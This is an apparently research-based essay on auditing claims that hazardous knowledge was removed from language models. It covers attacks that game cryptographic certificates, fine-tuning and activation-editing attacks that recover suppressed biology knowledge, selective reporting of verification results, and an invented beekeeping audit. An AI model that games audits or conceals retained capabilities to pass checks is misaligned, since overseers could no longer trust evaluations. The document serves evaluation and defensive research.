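*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) shows how a valid proof can support a false conclusion. The paper studies certificates of accuracy, fairness and privacy rather than unlearning. In its main example, an insurer that saves money by denying claims must prove to an auditor that its model judges them accurately.

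The attack works if the insurer knows the audit cases before it commits to a model. It adds every audit case to its training data with the correct answer, then surrounds each with near-copies labelled "deny". A decision tree trained honestly on this data gets every audit case right and denies nearly everything else. The insurer can truthfully prove both that it followed the training procedure and that the model passed the audit. In experiments, models with over 99% accuracy on the audit data scored below 30% on new cases from the same source.

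The cryptography worked as designed, but it certified performance on one fixed dataset, and the auditor wanted to know about future cases. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, in several cases because their designers had suggested using public audit data. Standard statistical tests did not reliably expose the altered training data, because the attacker could add extra copies of the audit cases until the two datasets looked alike. Dixit and colleagues analysed a different kind of forgery, but this result is a reason to doubt that statistical tests will catch a determined forger.

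The privacy attack is closer to unlearning because it targets a proof that a procedure was run. Differentially private training adds enough noise to mask the effect of any one record. If a developer secretly includes many copies of a person's record, the noise no longer protects that person, but the developer can still prove that it ran the training correctly.

Luck and colleagues repair the accuracy certificate by changing the order of events. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then draws fresh test cases, and only then does the developer prove the result. If the auditor allows a margin of δ above the required error rate t, a model that passes has a true error rate of at most t + 2δ, except with probability

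2 × e^(−2nδ²),

where n is the number of test cases. With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, this is less than one in a thousand. The repair doesn't carry over directly to the privacy certificate, because the developer still supplies the training data.

### What a proof of unlearning establishes

Write θ and θ′ for the weights before and after unlearning, F for the forget set, and U for the agreed method. Leaving aside the records of the dataset's history, a valid proof establishes that the developer knows θ, θ′ and F that match its published commitments and satisfy

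θ′ = U(θ, F).

"Knows" has its cryptographic meaning here, but the auditor never runs the extractor or sees the weights. Even if it did, it would still have to test whether a capability can be recovered, like anyone who had just downloaded the model.

Even if a developer proved that it ran RMU on Zephyr-7B with the published settings, removing one direction from the activations at each layer would still restore the model's biology score. A proof that a developer pretrained a model on filtered data would be better evidence of removal, because filtered models have withstood long relearning attacks. But that evidence comes from the attacks on those models, and the proof would show only that the developer used the same procedure. It would not reveal hazardous text that the filter had missed.

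### Proving an extraction test

A developer could instead prove the result of an attack. It would prove that it knows weights matching its commitment and that, after a specified attack on those weights, the model scores no higher than a set threshold on held-out questions. The auditor could check this proof without seeing the weights.

Parts of such a proof already exist. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs that a fine-tuned model came from particular starting weights, a committed dataset and a stated training program, including its optimiser and data sampling method. VeriLoRA proves fine-tuning with LoRA. Either could in principle cover a relearning attack that trains only added weights, though an attacker with the weights could also retrain the whole network.

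The auditor would have to choose the attack and the questions after the developer commits to the model. Otherwise the developer could train the model to resist that attack, or pick settings under which the attack fails. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, warn that providers may present only the verification results that make them look compliant. Since the result of fine-tuning varies with its settings, the developer would also have to provide proofs for many runs and report the highest recovery among them.

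Getting enough fresh questions is a practical obstacle. Deeb and Roger measured recovery on 157 held-out questions. By the bound above, keeping the chance of a wrong verdict below 5% with that many questions requires a margin of about 11 points. A developer claiming at most 30% accuracy after the attack would pass with a measured accuracy of 41%, and the auditor could conclude only that the true accuracy is no higher than 52%. Reducing the margin to 2 points and the error rate to one in a thousand would take about 10,000 questions. At the WMDP's cost per question, writing them would cost more than half a million dollars, and the auditor could not safely reuse them on models trained after the questions were released.

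Computation is the other obstacle. Maheri and colleagues say that their two-hour proof takes less computation than proving a single prediction with typical methods. At two hours each, proving the answers to WMDP's 1,273 biology questions would take about 15 weeks on one machine, for one test without fine-tuning on a model about 80 times smaller than Zephyr-7B. Specialised proof systems should reduce the computation, but proving a relearning attack with many runs on a large language model still looks impractical.

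Even a proof that was practical to generate would show only that certain attacks failed. It would rule out a made-up result or a test on different weights, but it would not make a failed attack stronger evidence that the capability is gone.

Auditors often have simpler options than a zero-knowledge proof. If the weights are public, anyone can run the attack. If they are secret, the developer can run it inside trusted hardware, a sealed part of a processor that signs a record of what it computed. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest such hardware as a replacement for their proofs, but warn that it requires trust in the manufacturer, has limited memory, may not work well with graphics processors, and can leak information. For an attack on a large model, these drawbacks are probably easier to accept than the computation a proof would require.

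## What a removal claim should state

A useful removal claim specifies the tasks, the attacks and their budget, the reference model and the margin of error. Without these details, "We tried to recover the capability and failed" could describe an afternoon of prompting or months of fine-tuning. The following audit shows how the details fit together. The audit and its numbers are invented, and its subject, beekeeping, is harmless.

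### Planning an audit

A developer has edited a model with a billion parameters to remove its knowledge of beekeeping and wants to release the weights. The original model answers 71% of four-option beekeeping questions correctly. Before running any attack, an auditor publishes this plan:

1. The target is what a beekeeping manual teaches, such as how long a queen takes to develop or how to stop a colony from swarming. Insect biology and gardening are outside the target, and the model should keep them.
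2. The attacker has the weights, 600 practice questions, and 200 hours on one graphics processor for each attack.
3. The auditor will run four attacks: rewording the questions, removing a direction from the activations, fine-tuning on gardening and insect texts, and fine-tuning on the practice questions. Each attack may try 40 settings.
4. The reference model has the same design and training data as the original, except that the developer filtered out texts on beekeeping.
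5. The edited model passes if no attack leaves it more than 5 points above the reference model.

This is the (B, δ) standard, with B set by points 2 and 3 and δ by point 5.

Once the developer has committed to the weights, experts write 4,600 new questions. The auditor uses 600 for practice, 400 for choosing each attack's settings and 3,600 for the final test. Questions that rely on the same fact stay in the same group.

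To check that the attacks work, the auditor also runs them on a copy of the original model edited with RMU, a method known to leave knowledge behind. To rule out general damage, the auditor checks that the developer's model still does well in insect biology and gardening and can learn an unrelated subject at a normal rate.

### How many questions are enough

Deeb and Roger's final test had only 157 questions. On a test that small, luck can move a guessing model's score well above or below 25%. The standard error measures the typical size of that movement:

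standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of questions. With p = 0.25 and n = 157, it is about 3.5 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting it beside every score and multiplying it by 1.96 to get a 95% margin, which here is about 7 points.

A score of 31% is therefore consistent with guessing. But a model that retained 8% of the answers and guessed the rest would also average 31%, and the answers it retained might include the one an attacker needs.

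Comparing two models takes about twice as many questions, because luck affects both scores:

| 95% margin | Questions to compare one model with a fixed 25% | Questions to compare two models |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 150 | 290 |
| 5 points | 290 | 580 |
| 2 points | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| 1 point | 7,200 | 14,400 |

These figures are lower than those for certificates because they are based on an approximation for accuracies near 25%, while the certificates are based on a more cautious bound that holds at any accuracy.

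When both models answer the same questions, the auditor can compare their scores question by question. Miller shows that this reduces the error if the models tend to get the same questions right. A correlation of 0.5 between their scores would halve the number of questions in the last column. But two models with almost no knowledge of the subject may have only weakly correlated scores, so the beekeeping audit uses 3,600 questions, the number needed with no correlation.

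Related questions make a test score less precise. On a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times what the simple formula gave. Reducing it to the simple formula's figure would take nine times as many questions. Hazardous-knowledge tests could have the same problem if their writers draw several questions from each research paper.

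### When the best attack is the luckiest

A real attacker will keep whichever attack works best, so it makes sense for an auditor to report the most successful attack's result. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) did this when testing whether 21 models would still refuse harmful requests after tampering. For each model and each of nine attacks, it tried 40 settings and reported the most harmful result, excluding attacks that lowered the model's general exam score by more than 10%.

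On a small test, however, the highest score is partly due to luck. Suppose an auditor runs 40 attacks, using 157 questions, on a model whose answers are no better than chance. If the results are independent, the highest score will average about 32.5%, and there is a 64% chance that at least one score will exceed the 95% margin. Similar attacks tend to get the same questions right by chance, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

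The beekeeping audit avoids this bias by choosing settings on separate questions. The best of 40 settings might score almost 30% on the 400 selection questions even if the model contains no beekeeping knowledge. The auditor discards that score and runs the chosen setting once on the 3,600 final questions. The auditor also searches 40 settings for the reference model, so both models get the same amount of search.

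Standard corrections for running many tests can make a removal claim too easy to pass. *K-Bench* (2026), an unlearning benchmark, registers its tests in advance and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. This suits its purpose of finding out whether an unlearning method changed anything. But if an auditor required stronger evidence of leftover knowledge as the number of attacks grew, a developer could make the claim easier to pass by adding useless attacks.

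Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that two models are equivalent. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026), another unlearning benchmark, warns that passing its own statistical criteria "is not an equivalence test". An equivalence test requires the whole interval of plausible differences to lie within a margin chosen in advance.

The beekeeping audit therefore requires the upper end of the 95% interval to be below 5 points for every attack. If one attack really gives the edited model an advantage of more than 5 points, the model can pass only if that attack's result is misleadingly low. This happens at most about 2.5% of the time, however many other attacks the auditor runs.

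### The result and how to word it

The auditor gets these results on the 3,600 final questions:

| Attack | Edited model | Reference model | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 25.6% | −0.3 points (−2.3 to 1.7) |
| Rewording | 26.4% | 26.0% | 0.4 points (−1.6 to 2.4) |
| Removing a direction | 27.1% | 25.8% | 1.3 points (−0.7 to 3.3) |
| Fine-tuning on gardening and insect texts | 28.9% | 27.4% | 1.5 points (−0.6 to 3.6) |
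| Fine-tuning on practice questions | 34.4% | 31.8% | 2.6 points (0.4 to 4.8) |

The edited model passes, because every interval ends below 5 points. The last interval also starts above zero, so the model probably kept a little of its knowledge. The fine-tuning attack raised the RMU copy from 27% to 66%, so the attack can recover hidden knowledge when there is some. The auditor also fine-tuned both models on beekeeping manuals until they scored 60%, which took 9 million tokens for the edited model and 10 million for the reference model.

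The developer could then write:

> We ran four attacks on the edited model with full access to the weights, 600 practice questions and 200 processor-hours per attack. On 3,600 unseen four-option questions, the attacked model scored less than 5 points above a model pretrained without beekeeping texts. The largest difference was 2.6 points (95% interval 0.4 to 4.8), so some knowledge probably remains. Relearning the subject from manuals took 90% as much text as learning it for the first time. We did not test written advice, longer attacks, or prompts that include beekeeping texts.

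The audit doesn't support the shorter claim "Our model no longer knows beekeeping." Even the longer statement is more uncertain than its intervals show, because they account for luck in the choice of questions but not for how the result could change if a second reference model were pretrained or a different filter were used.

### What tested attacks say about untested ones

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined how accurately known attacks predict the success of new ones. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model from each method. Adding one published TAR model gave them 65 in total. They measured how much WMDP biology accuracy their 11 prompt and tampering attacks recovered from each model.

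Testing with prompt attacks alone badly underestimated how much knowledge remained. Circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues ranked as the best unlearning method overall, lowered accuracy from 70% to 26%. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 samples from non-hazardous biology papers restored more than 25 percentage points of accuracy.

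Fine-tuning gave a more cautious estimate. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. As a further test, colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a prompt attack that most of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 models.

This evidence is narrower than it looks, because all 65 models came from the same original model, and versions produced by the same method resemble one another. Che and colleagues also found that the predictions worked less well for a separate biology test from the Institute, where the success of most tampering attacks added little information beyond the models' WMDP scores.

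Later studies have tested other predictors, with mixed results. Goel and colleagues found that their measure of residual knowledge correlated strongly with attack success in models of up to 7 billion parameters. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) compared eight measures of a model's internal activity with the success of four attacks. The relationship was stable and statistically significant for an attack that adds material to the prompt, but it was not significant for optimised prompts, activation edits or membership inference.

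An audit that includes strong fine-tuning is reasonable evidence about new prompt attacks, but much weaker evidence about new ways to fine-tune. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers of tamper-resistant models often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, whereas other researchers found in tests that the most resistant models withstood several hundred. A removal claim should therefore identify who ran the attacks and include the date of the claim, so readers can tell which attacks came later.

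### A model can pass and still be dangerous

Suppose the auditor repeats the beekeeping test with the relevant page of a manual in each prompt. The edited model now scores 83% and the reference model 84%. The removal claim still holds, because the edited model has no advantage, but anyone who has a manual can get good beekeeping advice from either model.

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that even perfect unlearning has this problem, which also affected the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. In its example, a model has learned that a tiger is a big, striped cat and that a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. If the developer completely removes the concept of a tiger, a user can still describe one in the prompt, and the model can reason about it using its remaining concepts of cats, size and stripes. Removing those concepts as well would damage the model's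 knowledge of zebras.

They conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs, which is possible for an online service but not for released weights.

Barez and colleagues raise a harder problem, which is that a model may not need to be given the missing material. They distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from a capability, which can arise from combining many facts and skills. A model that has lost its knowledge of a security exploit might reconstruct it from basic programming concepts. Removing those concepts would make the model useless for ordinary programming, and removing a detailed understanding of vulnerabilities could also stop it from recognising and avoiding similar ones. Barez and colleagues therefore want testers to check whether a model can rebuild a capability indirectly, as well as whether it can recall the deleted material.

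Removal and safety are separate claims. A removal claim compares the edited model with the reference model, while safety depends on how much either model helps an attacker and on what the attacker could do without them. If the reference model can use its knowledge of insects to work out how to stop a colony from swarming, the edited model may do so too and still pass the audit.

This reply preserves the definition but makes a removal claim less reassuring. Removal probably helps most when a hazard depends on rare facts that an attacker would struggle to find, and least when ordinary textbooks and good reasoning are enough. As models get better at reasoning, more hazards may fall into the second group. A removal claim should therefore report both models' scores as well as the difference between them, and should include scores with extra reasoning time and with relevant documents in the prompt.

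### What regulators and developers ask for

Most current rules and guidance focus on whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous, not on whether a developer has removed a capability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is one example. The code is optional, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but developers must meet the underlying legal rules in some way. The European Commission was due to start enforcing those rules in August 2026.

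The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers who sign it to use state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning methods that draw out everything a model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), these methods must match the abilities of likely misusers, and fine-tuning is one of the code's examples. The code's glossary lists large enough samples, statistical power, and separate training and test data among the ways to show that a result is sound. The beekeeping audit has all three. The code uses "safe reference models" to mean models with capabilities similar to those of the model being assessed, not models that lack a particular capability.

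*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A report should state the number of questions, the elicitation methods, the uncertainty, and which safeguards were active during testing. For full credit, it should also state which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether the developer chose them before the test. In one example, a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, rules out expert skill at solving laboratory problems. An edited model could score below such a threshold because it had lost the skill or because the testers failed to elicit it.

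In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied these criteria to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports included full details of elicitation or specified what evidence would overturn its conclusions. All three used versions of the same virology test, but only the Gemini report included labelled confidence intervals for it. The companies published these reports in spring 2025, before the criteria existed, so the reports are a poor guide to what developers report now.

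Guidance from 2026 covers more of the statistics. In February, NIST, the US standards agency, published a method for estimating how accurate a model would be on questions beyond those in a benchmark. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of ten governments' AI institutes and agencies, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they choose a test, check that the test has enough questions, and make a serious effort to elicit the capability. But it doesn't cover adversarial testing or the interpretation of results, and a removal claim depends on both. In practice, most published evaluations still give scores without error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing models.

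McCaslin and colleagues ask for a human baseline or some other comparison, and the international network suggests human or AI baselines. Neither requires a comparison with a model that never learned the material. A developer could follow both sets of advice and still leave readers unable to tell whether it had removed a capability or only suppressed it.
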